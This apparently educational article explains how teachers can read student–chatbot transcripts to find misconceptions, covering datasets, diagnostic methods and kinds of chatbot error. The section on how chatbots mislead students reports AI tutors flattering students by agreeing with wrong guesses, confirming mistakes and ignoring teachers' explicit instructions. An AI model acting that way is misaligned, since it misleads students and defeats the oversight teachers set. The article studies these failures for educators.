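# Student–chatbot transcripts: what educators can learn from them about AI-assisted reasoning

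## What is a student–chatbot transcript, and how does a teacher come to see one?

A student–chatbot transcript is the saved text of a conversation between a student and a chatbot, with both sides' messages in order. When students ask a chatbot to explain a topic, check an answer or fix a program, they type out some of their thinking. Teachers, schools and universities read these conversations, or AI-written summaries of them, to learn what the student has misunderstood, what the chatbot got wrong, and how much of the thinking was the student's own.

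Teachers have long asked students to show their working, and an exercise book, like a student–chatbot transcript, records some of it. EdSurge's *A New Classroom Use for Artificial Intelligence*, a podcast write-up from November 2026, starts from the observation that a teacher with a full classroom catches only a fraction of the reasoning behind students' answers, and that some of this reasoning now happens in chats with an AI tutor, where the teacher doesn't see it.

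### Language models, chatbots and AI tutors

A large language model is a computer program trained on a vast amount of text to predict how a text continues. It writes a reply by predicting one token (a word or fragment of a word) after another. Developers usually then train the model further to hold a conversation, follow instructions and avoid harmful content, as Dartmouth's list of AI keywords explains. Neither stage of training guarantees that a fluent reply is true. Information that a model makes up is usually called a "hallucination", a term defined in plain English in the UK Government Analysis Function's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) glossary and prompt library*.

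A chatbot is an application, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, through which a person converses with a model. When a student sends a message (a prompt), the application gives the model the conversation so far and a system prompt, which contains written instructions that the student normally does not see. The model uses all of this text to produce its next reply. An early mistake therefore remains in the text the model uses for later replies. The same model can also behave quite differently in chatbots with different system prompts.

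An AI tutor is a chatbot that someone has instructed or trained to teach, for example by giving hints instead of answers. The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook* (2026) likewise distinguishes general-purpose chatbots from educational tools with a deliberate teaching purpose. A chatbot's instructions visibly affect the transcript. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) compares conversations from several courses. In one, a chatbot named DrMattTabolism gave answers when students pressed for them but kept adding questions, and its conversations averaged 9.0 messages. In another, a chatbot named DrNucleicAlice was instructed to reply only with guiding questions until the student had demonstrated understanding, and its conversations averaged 14.5 messages. Some of the extra length surely comes from the instructions, so a long transcript is weak evidence that a student was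 diligent.

Teachers can also write the instructions themselves. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) collects 217 chatbots that 85 educators in higher education built on Playlab, a nonprofit platform that requires no programming. The median length of the instructions was 296 words. Most of the chatbots supported tasks such as drafting (45%) or provided information (26%) rather than strictly tutoring students, and 24% were designed to facilitate learning. Only 8.3% had the platform's setting for discouraging direct answers switched on.

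### What the saved text contains

At minimum, a transcript is a list of messages labeled by sender, but most systems keep more. In Liu and colleagues' records, each message has a role (user or assistant), its content, a timestamp and any attached files. Each conversation also links to a second record with the teacher's instructions, the choice of model and the reference files. The open *Dataset of GenAI-Assisted Information Problem Solving in Education* (2026) has one row for each of its 3,542 exchanges, with a pseudonymous student number and separate times for the question and the reply.

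The timestamps show how long a student took to respond. In the *EduWild* conversations the median was 59 seconds, which is long enough to read a reply and think a little, though the student may have spent that time on something else.

A reader needs the teacher's instructions to the chatbot to tell whether the teacher meant to allow a particular reply. Suppose a chatbot writes a full draft of an essay. If its instructions include "never write the essay for the student", an example from Liu and colleagues' codebook, the chatbot has broken a rule. Without the instructions, the reader sees only a request and a helpful answer.

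Real transcripts are also short, and the chatbot writes most of the text. The students and other intended users in *EduWild* wrote a median of three messages per conversation and nine words per message, while the chatbots' messages had a median of 141 words. Of the conversations, 28% ended after a single exchange. A typical transcript may therefore contain about thirty words from the student, and it leaves out anything the student worked out on paper or with a friend.

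### How transcripts reach educators

Teachers can see transcripts most directly through a platform that saves chats for them. SchoolAI's *Student Insights Dashboard* describes how this works with the company's classroom chatbot, Sidekick. A teacher first sees a list of students, each with a short description of the latest chat, a coloured bar for the tone of the conversation and a count of alerts. Clicking on a student and then on a chat opens the full conversation with timestamps, which the company calls "the real chat transcript, not a summary". For lessons that take place in a SchoolAI session, another screen groups students by misconception and by who needs support. Teachers can open chats only for their own students, and administrators can see them too.

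Other chatbot makers give teachers similar access. According to Khan Academy's *How do I view my students' Khanmigo chat history?*, teachers can find every past conversation with its tutor, Khanmigo, under the student's name in the class roster, with a red notice under any exchange flagged by the moderation system. Instructors using Oxford University Press's study assistant can open the full chat history of all students in their course, according to *Can I access previous conversations in the AI Study Assistant?*

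The strength of this route is that the student does not choose what the teacher sees. But it covers only chats on the platform, so if a student closes Sidekick and asks ChatGPT instead, the dashboard has no record of it. These pages are also the makers' own descriptions of their features. They establish that a teacher can open the chat, but not whether the class screen shows the right misconceptions.

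With a general-purpose chatbot, the teacher usually depends on the student to share the conversation. When instructors ask to see students' AI use, the University of Central Florida tells students to make the chats public by link and keep them until the instructor has graded the assignment. Saint Louis University's Reinert Center suggests that instructors ask for all drafts, the AI dialogue, and both the chat results the student used and those they didn't. Some teachers grade the conversation itself. Mike Kentz, a former school and college teacher interviewed by EdSurge, limits the chats to about ten messages to keep grading manageable.

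According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a link shared from a personal account opens a snapshot of the conversation. Messages the student adds later do not appear unless the student updates the link, and the student can choose to share only one response. Links from a university's ChatGPT Edu workspace can include messages added after sharing, but only eligible members of that workspace can open them. Deleting the conversation removes either kind of link, which is presumably why Central Florida asks students to keep their chats.

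Even a complete link shows only one conversation, and the student may have had others. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) analysed students' whole recorded history, rather than excerpts they chose, by paying 36 undergraduates $10 each to donate an export of their entire account. Few instructors could reasonably ask their students for a full export.

The last way to see transcripts is through research datasets, which is the only way for an educator who has no students using chatbots. *The StudyChat Dataset* (McNichols, Ikram and Lan, 2025) contains 2,214 conversations from an artificial intelligence course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 2024 and 2025. The researchers built a web application that resembled ChatGPT and ran on GPT-4o mini. They told students to use it however they liked on their programming assignments, with no effect on their grades. The dataset also includes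 924 graded submissions, so a reader can compare what students asked with what they handed in.

Such a dataset shows patterns across a whole course, but the students are someone else's, and only those who consented are included (203 of the 295 in this course). The researchers also had to remove 6,413 possible pieces of identifying information, many of them in pasted error messages, where a folder name can reveal the student's name. Most collections are closed to protect students' privacy. Of the five datasets in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, only StudyChat is public, and Liu and colleagues plan to share theirs only with researchers who sign an agreement not to re-identify anyone.

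### An invented transcript about decimals

An invented three-turn example shows what the full text can add. In turn 1 the student writes that 0.35 is bigger than 0.4, because 35 is more than 4. In turn 2 the chatbot replies that 0.4 is bigger, because the decimal with fewer digits is bigger. In turn 3 the student concludes that 0.5 is bigger than 0.62.

The chatbot's answer in turn 2 is right. Four tenths is 40 hundredths, and 40 hundredths is more than 35. Its reason is wrong, since the number of digits after the point does not settle which decimal is bigger, and in turn 3 the student applies the false rule faithfully and gets a false result. A teacher who sees only the chatbot's first answer, that 0.4 is bigger, sees nothing amiss and misses both errors, the student's and the chatbot's. (A leading model of late 2026 would be unlikely to stumble over anything so elementary. The example is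 simple so that the mistake is easy to see.)

Both false rules are familiar to people who study how children learn decimals. The University of Melbourne's *Summary of Misconceptions about Decimal Numbers* calls them "longer-is-larger" and "shorter-is-larger". They are hard to spot because each often gives the right answer. Olivier (1989), in *Handling Pupils' Misconceptions*, points out that comparing 0.4 with 0.32 cannot expose a pupil who believes the shortest decimal is the biggest, because that rule gives the right answer. Comparing 0.4 with 0.62 hides the opposite rule in the same way. The invented chatbot's reply is like the first example, since its rule is wrong but gives the right answer for the numbers compared.

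The numbers in turn 3 also help a teacher work out when the error began. If the student had kept to the original idea, that 62 is more than 5, the answer would have been 0.62, which is correct. The student's wrong answer fits the chatbot's rule instead.

### Slips, misconceptions and chatbot-induced errors

Olivier defines slips as wrong answers that people, including experts, occasionally give through carelessness and readily correct. If the student had typed 0.35 while meaning 0.53, that would be a slip. A misconception is an underlying belief that produces systematic errors whenever the same circumstances come up. When pupils in a South African mathematics competition had to pick the largest of five decimals, 38% correctly chose 0.62, but 29% chose 0.532 and 25% chose 0.4. The wrong answers cluster on the two options that the two false rules predict, whereas carelessness would have scattered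 them more evenly.

The reason the student gives in turn 1 points to a misconception the student brought to the conversation, but one message is thin evidence of a stable belief. The University of Melbourne's *Prevalence and Persistence of Misconceptions* reports on 3,204 Australian students who took a 30-item decimals test about every six months between 1995 and 1999. Students whose answers followed the longer-is-larger pattern had a 44% chance of showing it again on the next test. Some of the others had corrected their thinking, and some had moved to a different wrong idea.

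A chatbot-induced error is a wrong belief or answer that the student took from the chatbot, as in turn 3. A reader needs turn 2 to identify it. In the same Australian data, 17% of Year 7 students followed the shorter-is-larger pattern without a chatbot, so a teacher who saw only the claim that 0.5 is bigger than 0.62 would have good reason to think the student already had the idea before the chat.

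The line between errors a student brought and errors a chatbot induced is not always clear. Liu and colleagues give the example of a student who writes that 7 × 8 = 54 and a chatbot that replies "Exactly right, well done." The student made the error, but the chatbot made it worse by confirming it. An idea the student brought may also have come from last month's lesson. Steinle (2004), in *Changes with Age in Students’ Misconceptions of Decimal Numbers*, found support for the hypothesis that some misconceptions come from new teaching interfering with what students already know. A chatbot-induced error can also become a misconception if the student keeps using it, but a transcript that stops at turn 3 is too short to show whether this happened.

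### How trials report their results

Transcripts alone rarely show whether chatbots cause students to learn more or less. McNichols and colleagues found that students who asked their chatbot for conceptual understanding and coding help tended to do better on assignments and exams. The questions may have helped, or stronger students may ask better questions. A randomised trial separates these possibilities by assigning students to treatments at random. If the groups are large enough, they will be alike on average in ability, motivation and everything else, so a difference between them at the end is most likely due to the treatment.

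Liu and colleagues ran such a trial with 200 American college students, who played the part of a chatbot's intended user. Half got a teacher's original chatbot, and half got the same chatbot with extra instructions meant to prevent common failures. Incorrect content appeared in 10.3% of conversations with the original chatbots and 2.1% of those with the modified ones. The rate fell by 8.2 percentage points, which is a relative reduction of about 80% (8.2 divided by 10.3). Both figures are correct, but the relative reduction sounds more impressive, so it helps to check which one a study uses.

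Test scores need another yardstick, because ten points on one test may mean far more than ten points on another. Researchers therefore often divide the difference between the groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{average with AI} - \text{average without AI}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

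If one group averages 63 points, the other 60, and the standard deviation is 15, the effect is 3/15, or 0.2 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an improvement of that size would move a student from the middle of the class to ahead of about 58% of it.

Any such figure is an estimate, and careful researchers report a range around it. A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true effect, given the data and the assumptions of the statistical model. The more common 95% confidence interval is written the same way but has a different meaning. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true value. For the drop in incorrect content, Liu and colleagues report a confidence interval from 2.6 to 14.1 percentage points, which is wide but includes only improvements. An interval from a loss of 0.1 standard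 deviations to a gain of 0.3 would not establish whether the chatbot had helped.

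## How can a student's misconception be found in a conversation?

In turn 1 of the decimals transcript, the student wrote that 0.35 is bigger than 0.4 because 35 is more than 4. A teacher who wants to correct the thinking behind this wrong answer first has to find out what that thinking is. In *Professional Noticing of Children's Mathematical Thinking*, Jacobs, Lamb and Philipp split this skill into three parts: attending to the child's strategy, interpreting what the child understands, and deciding how to respond based on that understanding.

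### Choosing a question that separates two explanations

Attending here means noticing that the student compared 35 with 4 and did not mention how many digits each number has. Interpreting is harder because several ideas lead to the same choice. The University of Melbourne summary of decimal misconceptions describes at least four. A whole number thinker treats the digits after the point as a whole number, so 35 is more than 4. Some of these students simply choose the longer decimal. A column overflow thinker knows the names of the columns but puts both digits in the first one, reading 0.35 as 35 tenths, which is more than 4 tenths. A zero-makes-small thinker reasons much like a whole number thinker but has also learned that a decimal with a zero right after the point is small.

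The student's reason counts against the idea about length but fits the other three. A well-chosen second comparison narrows down those three. The table shows which number each kind of student would pick as larger.

| Way of thinking | 0.35 or 0.4 | 0.043 or 0.5 | 0.021 or 0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits form a whole number | 0.35 | 0.043 | equal |
| Longer decimal is larger | 0.35 | 0.043 | 0.021 |
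| Column overflow | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Zero makes small | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Correct understanding | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.21 |

Suppose the teacher asks which is larger, 0.043 or 0.5. If the student picks 0.043, because 43 is more than 5, the student is probably using whole number thinking. If the student correctly picks 0.5, a teacher who had not seen turn 1 might think the student understood decimals. But together with turn 1, the correct answer suggests column overflow or zero-makes-small thinking. No comparison in the table can distinguish those two, and the Melbourne researchers recommend talking to the child. A reasonable first question is "What does the 35 in 0.35 stand for?", since a column overflow thinker should answer "35 tenths".

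Even a good question can give a misleading picture of what a child thinks, because children often hold several ideas at once, some of them contradictory, and use different ones in different situations. A student who scores well may also still be influenced by a wrong idea. The preprint *Identifying distinct sources of whole number interference in children's decimal comparison* tested 178 American pupils in grades 6 to 8 and compared a high-performing group with a group that relied heavily on whole numbers. The groups differed in how much the length of a decimal misled them, but they were about equally susceptible to the other source of error, which is that 0.26 can seem larger than 0.8 because 26 is more than 8.

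Distinguishing such similar ideas is useful if students who hold them progress differently, and some evidence suggests they do. Steinle and Stacey (2004), in *Persistence of Decimal Misconceptions and Readiness to Move to Expertise*, followed students who generally chose the shorter decimal as the larger, as the student in turn 3 did. Some could still compare decimals of equal length. Others said 0.3 is larger than 0.4, perhaps because a third is larger than a quarter. On the next test, about eight months later, 13% of the first group showed exactly the same pattern, compared with 33% of the second. The first group was also more likely to have become expert (33% against 22%). A teacher could tell the two groups apart by asking which is larger, 0.3 or 0.4.

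Some answer patterns in that study still fitted more than one way of thinking. A student who thinks of 0.73 as something like 1/73 and one who thinks of it as something like −73 will both say it is smaller than 0.6. The Melbourne researchers later wrote a separate test with comparisons to zero to tell the two ways of thinking apart.

A teacher can only ask a separating question about an idea the teacher already knows of. Steinle and Stacey (2003) describe the same problem for researchers, who need to know how students think before they can write the questions, but need the questions to find out how students think. They solved it by revising their test repeatedly. Few teachers have time for that, and what researchers find doesn't always reach them. According to Steinle, about a quarter of students in grades 7 to 10 chose the decimal with the fewest digits as the largest, a behaviour that is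 not well known among teachers.

### How accurately do people diagnose misconceptions?

One-to-one tutors can miss most of a student's wrong ideas. Jeong, Siler and Chi (1997), in *Can Tutors Diagnose Students' Understanding?*, had 11 undergraduates teach 22 eighth graders how blood circulates. Each undergraduate taught one student however they liked, and a second using only prompts that encouraged the student to explain more, without supplying any content. Twice in each session, the student drew the path of the blood, and the tutor separately drew the path they believed the student had in mind.

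The tutors detected 7% of the incorrect ideas that the students showed in their drawings. They detected none when they taught freely and 13% when they prompted for explanations. They were much better at noticing gaps, recognising 63% of the cases where a student lacked a piece of correct knowledge. Tutors correctly identified a student's overall picture of the circulation 82% of the time when the student had the most correct picture, but only 15% of the time when the student had any other. Most tutors seem to have assumed that students knew what they had just heard.

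These results come from beginners, and equipment failure left data from only 15 of the 22 pairs. The prompting session always came second, so practice may explain part of the improvement. But 7% is so low that the tutors would have needed to improve enormously to become reliable.

More recent studies have tested trainee teachers in simulated classrooms, where the researchers know what each virtual student is supposed to think. Fiedler, Schönle and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting pre-service teachers’ diagnostic skills*, asked 107 trainee biology teachers to diagnose a total of 3,153 explanations of evolution. The trainees could sort the explanations into broad categories but struggled to identify specific misconceptions, especially in answers that mixed scientific and unscientific ideas. This is worrying for anyone who reads transcripts, because a student who has just heard a correct explanation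 may well give such a mixed answer.

Some of the trainees had a chatbot that supplied background knowledge, and some also had a second chatbot that gave feedback on how they were working. Those with both used the support more often, but neither arrangement made the diagnoses significantly more accurate. The trainees' knowledge about teaching the subject and their mental load did matter.

Skill at diagnosing one kind of answer may not carry over to another. Poser, Harms and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-service science teachers’ judgment accuracy across science competencies*, used the same simulation to study 53 trainees. Those who judged students' explanations of natural phenomena accurately were not significantly better than the others at judging how students evaluated and used scientific information. A study of 53 people can easily miss a modest correlation, so this is a first indication at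 most.

None of these studies asked experienced teachers to read chatbot transcripts. Someone reading a transcript can go back over a message and doesn't have to plan the next sentence of a lesson at the same time, which should reduce the mental load. But the conversation is already over, so the reader can't ask the student about 0.043 and 0.5.

### Grouping a semester of messages by computer

A single course can produce more conversations than its instructor has time to read closely. Computational grounded theory divides the work between a computer and human readers. In ordinary grounded theory, researchers read their material and derive categories from it instead of starting with a fixed list. In the computational version, a program first groups similar passages, and people then interpret and revise the groups.

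Dange and Lopez (2026), in *Chatbot Conversations in Physics Education*, applied the method to an online Modern Physics course at the University of Texas at Arlington in fall 2024. Topics included relativity, quantum mechanics and nuclear physics. Students could type quiz or homework questions into the UTA Study Buddy Bot, an AI tutor built on an OpenAI model, and get guided, step-by-step explanations. Of about 62 students, 47 agreed to take part, and they sent 1,642 requests over the semester. They used the chatbot most around exams, with 92 requests on the day of the first exam.

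The dialogue in the study came to roughly 1,100 pages. The study reports 12.65 million tokens of input, but much of that was instructions and course material that the system sent to the model again with every request. Dange and Lopez removed the chatbot's replies, timestamps, duplicates, and any student message of fewer than 20 characters, which left 1,504 messages.

The first step was to turn each message into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that a small language model calculates from a sentence. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. If each message is pictured as a point in space, "What is the energy of the ground state?" lies close to other questions about ground states and far from a joke about a film.

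In the second step, a program grouped points that lay close together into clusters and listed each cluster's most distinctive words, such as "mass", "rest" and "MeV" (a unit of energy). It classed messages that fitted no cluster as outliers, and the first run left 234 of them.

Human readers became involved at the third step, when Dange and Lopez went through the outliers, ran the program on them again and assigned all but 18 to a cluster. They then read typical messages to choose names for the resulting 47 clusters. Since 47 topics are too many to take in at once, they used another program to merge similar clusters and settled on five broad themes, such as relativistic motion and atomic structure.

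They concluded from these clusters that students confused the energy a particle has at rest with the energy of its motion (kinetic energy). Students also misnumbered energy levels when working out what light a particle emits, and asked about "the ground state" without saying which system they meant. The largest cluster in the September messages had little to do with physics (for example, "What's up fizzbot?") and contained 130 of the 344 messages.

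In the fourth step, confirmation, Dange and Lopez trained a simple statistical model on nine tenths of the messages, had it predict the themes of the remaining tenth, and repeated this until it had predicted the theme of every message once. It chose the right theme 90% of the time. They also read a sample from each theme and found no clear errors, only messages that could reasonably belong to two themes.

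The 90% is less impressive than it looks because one theme, about energy, fusion and forces, held 974 of the 1,486 messages left after the last outliers were removed. A program that put every message there would be right 66% of the time. More importantly, the labels the model predicted came from grouping the same messages, so its success confirms that the themes differ in wording but not that the students in a cluster shared a misconception. Showing that would require separate evidence, such as interviews or test answers from the same students.

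Many of the sample messages contain no visible misconception. The interface invited students to type in homework problems, so "What is the energy of a photon from n=3 to n=1?" could be a homework problem or a student's own question. In one cluster, many messages misspell "excited state" as "exited state", perhaps because students copied the same question. The clusters are therefore better evidence of which topics students brought to the chatbot than of what they got wrong. An instructor could still use them to decide which conversations to read in full.

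The method would probably also struggle with the decimals transcript. "0.62 is bigger than 0.5" and "0.5 is bigger than 0.62" contain the same words in a different order, so their embeddings are likely to be close and may well end up in the same cluster. A teacher would learn that students were comparing decimals, but not which students were doing it correctly.

### Matching a conversation to a list of known misconceptions

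Eedi, an online mathematics platform, starts from a list of misconceptions. Each wrong option in its multiple-choice questions corresponds to a particular misconception. But students also pick wrong options through slips, guessing or lack of interest, according to Eedi's *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue*, so the company wanted to use the conversation that follows a wrong answer as well.

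*Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds a student's misconception in three stages: generate, retrieve and rerank. In the first stage, a large language model receives the question, the student's answer and the dialogue, and writes a short description of what the student might believe. Because this description is in the model's own words, it may not match anything on Eedi's list.

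The second stage finds the items on the list that resemble it most. A small model turns the hypothesis and every listed misconception into embeddings, much as in the Arlington study. A program then calculates the cosine similarity between the hypothesis, $G$, and each listed misconception, $T$:

$$\text{similarity}(T, G) = \frac{T \cdot G}{\lVert T \rVert \, \lVert G \rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. The bottom treats each list as an arrow in space and multiplies the two arrows' lengths. Dividing by this product means that only the arrows' directions affect the score. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score (12 + 12)/(5 × 5), or 0.96. The program keeps the listed misconceptions with the highest scores.

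In the third stage, a language model reorders these candidates, and the one it places first is the system's diagnosis. In the version that used Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model was instructed to consider the mathematical concept, the type of error and the flaw in the reasoning.

#### The decimals example in three stages

Suppose Eedi had asked the student to pick the larger of 0.35 and 0.4, and a tutor had then drawn out the student's reason in turn 1. The first model might output "Treats the digits after the decimal point as a whole number." The second stage might return three candidates from the list, in this order: that shorter decimals are larger, that longer decimals are larger, and that the student does not know how to compare decimals. The first candidate is the opposite of what the student thinks, but it could rank highly because it shares most of its words with the second, and embeddings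 of this kind depend heavily on shared words. The last stage should correct the order, since a capable language model can infer that a student who picks 0.35 because 35 is larger than 4 does not believe that shorter decimals are larger.

The result would still be coarser than the teacher's diagnosis. The system can't distinguish whole number thinking from column overflow unless the list has a separate entry for each, and it does not ask the student about 0.043 and 0.5. The result would also depend on how much of the transcript the system received. By turn 3 the student has a second wrong idea, which came from the chatbot. Mitton and colleagues' data have one correct label per dialogue, so a system trained on that data would have to rank one of the two ideas first. Giving the system only the messages before the chatbot's first explanation would avoid this.

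#### What the tests found

Mitton and colleagues tested the system on conversations between students and human tutors. After each session, the tutor rated how likely it was that the student had a particular misconception, on a scale of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. The researchers kept the 922 dialogues rated 75 or 100, which contained 546 different misconceptions, most of them occurring only once. They used 70% of the data for training and 20% for testing, with no misconception in both. This makes the test hard, because the system has to recognise misconceptions that were not in its training data.

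The full system beat three simpler methods. The first looked for words shared by the dialogue and the listed misconceptions. The second compared their embeddings directly, without a hypothesis. The third gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from autumn 2025, the whole list of 546 misconceptions and asked for the ten most likely. Of the three, word matching was best at ranking the right misconception first, and embedding comparison was best at ranking it near the top. Claude did poorly with the long list, though the leading models of late 2026 might do better.

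The best version used Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model that the researchers had trained further on Eedi's data. Even before that training, Qwen roughly matched Claude in the same three-stage system, ranking the right misconception in the top three more often but in the top ten less often. A school or company can run a model of this size on its own computers, without sending students' conversations to an outside firm.

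When the researchers removed the last stage, which reorders the candidates, both Claude and Qwen did worse on every measure. Claude reordered the candidates in 229 cases and moved the right misconception up to first place in 73, including 24 where it had been second. These 73 leave out the cases in which the right misconception was already first, so 73 out of 229 is not an accuracy rate. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, made the order worse until the researchers trained it for the task. The first stage, which writes a hypothesis, had a more mixed effect. It clearly helped the trained version of Qwen, but the trained Llama placed the right misconception in its top three and top ten less often with a hypothesis than without one, probably because it was too weak at mathematics to write a good one.

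In a trial on 20 conversations, Claude's hypotheses also came closer to the tutors' labels when the prompt included examples of good and bad descriptions and a limit of 5 to 12 words. The average similarity was 0.615, up from 0.550 when the researchers simply asked for the core misconception, and the average length fell from 57 words to nine.

Higher similarity does not always mean a better diagnosis. In one case, the system's diagnosis was that a student rounded decimals below 1 down to 0 when estimating, while the tutor's was that the student confused dividing by a decimal with dividing by its reciprocal. Both misconceptions concern decimals, but they call for quite different lessons. In another case, the embedding stage predicted "Believes the number with more decimal places is closer to zero", while the tutor had written "Does not know how to compare decimal numbers." The last stage moved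 the tutor's label from second place to first, which counts as an improvement. But the embedding stage's prediction was more specific, and would have been more useful to a teacher if it was true of the student.

The tutors' labels are judgements, and novice tutors were poor at making them in Jeong and colleagues' study. Eedi's tutors had the advantage of knowing which wrong option the student had picked. But the researchers kept only the confident ratings, which left out doubtful cases where a wrong answer might have been a slip. The system always names a misconception, and the study does not show whether it could recognise when there was none.

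Programs can do much better when the possible labels are fixed in advance. *Cognitive-Uncertainty Guided Knowledge Distillation for Accurate Classification of Student Misconceptions*, from July 2026, reports 84% accuracy on algebra misconceptions with a small specialised model, compared with 68% for the best general-purpose model it tested. On another dataset, the right label was nearly always ranked first. A teacher may therefore get more from a program by giving it the five or six misconceptions common in a unit than by asking it to search a list of hundreds.

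### When there is too little to diagnose

Students often ask an AI tutor questions, but questions are weak evidence of what they understand. *Inferring what the student knows in one-to-one tutoring* analysed 44 sessions in which graduate students tutored undergraduates in research methods. The quality of the students' answers was the most reliable guide to their understanding, while the quality of their questions was only a marginal one. Their replies to "Do you understand?" were very misleading. If a student types "ok, makes sense" after a long explanation, that is therefore very weak evidence that the student understood it.

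Short answers can reveal more than long questions, but the Arlington method's filter for greetings and one-word replies would have removed "0.5 is bigger", which has only 13 characters. The researchers also deleted the chatbot's messages, so readers can't see what question a student was answering.

Eedi's system can handle short messages because it also uses the student's multiple-choice answer. In an example from Mitton and colleagues, a student answered that 7² is 14, then typed only "help", "49" and "ok" in the conversation. None of those messages reveals a misconception, so any diagnosis has to come from the 14. The tutor wrote that the student confused squaring with doubling, while the system wrote that the student multiplied the base by the exponent.

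Both descriptions fit, because both lead to 7 × 2 = 14. A teacher might try to distinguish between them by asking for 5³. A student who multiplies by the exponent will say 15, but a student who thinks squaring means doubling may well think cubing means tripling, and will also say 15. In that case the two labels describe the same habit, and the system's error was only in the wording. Because Eedi's system produces a ranked list, a teacher could take the top few candidates and ask the student a question that would distinguish between them.

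A misconception is hardest to find when the chatbot explains without asking what the student thinks. If the student in the decimals transcript had typed only "which is bigger, 0.35 or 0.4?" and the chatbot had answered at once, the transcript would contain neither the student's reasoning nor a wrong answer. The Arlington method would file the question under decimals. Eedi's method would have an answer to work with only if the student had first attempted one of its multiple-choice questions. A teacher could still ask the student, but the chatbot's explanation may already have changed the student's mind.

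Evidence of a misconception is easier to get during the conversation. Jeong and colleagues' tutors detected wrong ideas only when they had to make the student explain. A teacher who writes a chatbot's instructions can set a similar requirement, such as asking "How did you decide?" before explaining anything. Eedi also wants to pass its diagnoses to AI tutors during the conversation. An AI tutor choosing between two likely misconceptions could ask the question that distinguishes them itself, but Mitton and colleagues tested their system only on finished conversations with human tutors.

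## How do chatbots mislead students, and do students notice?

A wrong idea in a transcript sometimes comes from the chatbot. In the decimals example, the chatbot gave the right answer but justified it with a false rule, and the student then applied that rule and got the next comparison wrong. Teachers who read transcripts will come across at least four other kinds of chatbot error, some much easier to notice than others.

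### Five kinds of error

The most obvious kind is false content. In an example from Liu and colleagues' codebook, a student asks for the derivative of $x^3$, and the chatbot answers $3x$ instead of $3x^2$. A student could catch this error with a quick look at a textbook. A right answer with a wrong reason, as in the decimals transcript, is harder to catch, because a student who checks only the answer will find it correct.

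A chatbot can also confirm a student's mistake. *DICE* (2026) includes a simulated lesson in which the tutor responds "That's correct!" to a wrong answer. Older models were especially prone to this. In *TutorGym* (2025), four models from 2024 had to label steps in a student's work as correct or incorrect, and none did better than chance at recognising the incorrect ones. On one set of maths exercises, Claude 3.5 Haiku recognised 81% of the correct steps but only 25% of the incorrect ones, so it approved most steps whether they were right or wrong.

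Chatbots also make the opposite error of marking a correct answer wrong. Liu and colleagues describe a chatbot that rejects a student's valid alternative proof because it differs from the model answer. *MUSE* (2026) found a milder version of this error in open-source tutors, which frequently steered students away from a valid approach towards a different one on programming problems with several good solutions. Another tutor in *DICE* responds to a right answer with three more guiding questions before confirming it. Even if these tutors say nothing false, a student could easily conclude that the answer was wrong.

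Finally, a chatbot may agree with a guess because the student made it, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. When the guess is wrong, the reply can look exactly like any other that confirms a mistake. A sycophantic chatbot would have answered correctly if the student had asked without guessing, but a single transcript rarely shows what it would have said.

### How often do chatbots get things wrong?

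Liu and colleagues looked for errors in 900 conversations that students and other intended users had with 35 of the *EduWild* chatbots. They listed 29 failures, some factual and others concerning the flow of the conversation, how the chatbot interprets the student, or how it teaches.

The chatbot gave incorrect content in 91 conversations (10.1%). Confirming a student's mistake and marking a correct answer wrong have their own codes, and each appeared in no more than 10% of conversations. The most common failure was skipping a step the teacher had required, such as an opening check-in or a closing summary, which happened in 484 conversations (53.8%). In 16.6%, the chatbot did something the teacher had explicitly forbidden. A teacher who reads transcripts only for false statements would miss most of what went wrong, though a skipped summary usually does less harm than a false rule about decimals.

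All these figures count conversations, so one false sentence is enough to put a long chat in the 10.1%. They also depend heavily on the five busiest chatbots, which accounted for 56.4% of the conversations.

An LLM judge, meaning a language model that labels conversations in place of a human coder, did most of the labelling. Two of the researchers first coded 45 conversations independently and then settled their differences. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

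$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of labels on which two coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random at their usual rates. Coders who agree on 90% of labels when chance would produce 80% agreement have a kappa of 0.5. The two researchers had a kappa of 0.71 with each other, and the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a kappa of 0.85 with the researchers' final labels.

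That is high, but the figure pools all 29 codes. If incorrect content was as common in the 45 conversations as in the full set, there were only four or five cases of it, too few to show how reliably the judge spots a false statement. The researchers had also refined the codebook on the same 45 conversations, which probably raised the figure a little.

Liu and colleagues then tried to fix the six most common failures, including incorrect content. They left each teacher's instructions unchanged and added a "harness" made up of one extra prompt for each failure, an opening self-introduction, and a list of what the teacher expected the student to do. The prompt about incorrect content told the chatbot to check its calculations, admit uncertainty and not invent sources. In their trial with 200 students playing a role, the average number of these six failures per conversation fell from 1.406 to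 0.489.

The trial's large drop in incorrect content may be due less to better explanations than it seems. Four of the ten chatbots answered questions about syllabuses and course logistics, and in the described setup, the chatbots had the names of the attached course files but not their contents. A chatbot in that position can make fewer false statements by saying that it can't see the attendance policy, even if its explanations don't improve. The harness also seems to have led chatbots to give away the full solution too early more often, in 9.8% of conversations, up from 6.0%.

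#### Errors that are easy or hard to spot

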